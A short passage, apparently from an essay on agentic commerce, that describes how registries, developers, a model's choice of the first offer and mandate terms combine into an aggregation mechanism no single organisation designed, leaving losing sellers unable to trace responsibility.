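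In a typical purchase, several of these rules apply one after another. A registry returns ten sellers, the assistant's developer passes three of them to the model, and the model accepts the first offer. If something goes wrong, the terms of a mandate affect who bears the loss. Together these steps turn the wishes of one buyer and many sellers into one result, so they meet the definition of an aggregation mechanism. But no single organisation designed the whole sequence, and a seller who lost the sale would have trouble finding out which step was responsible.
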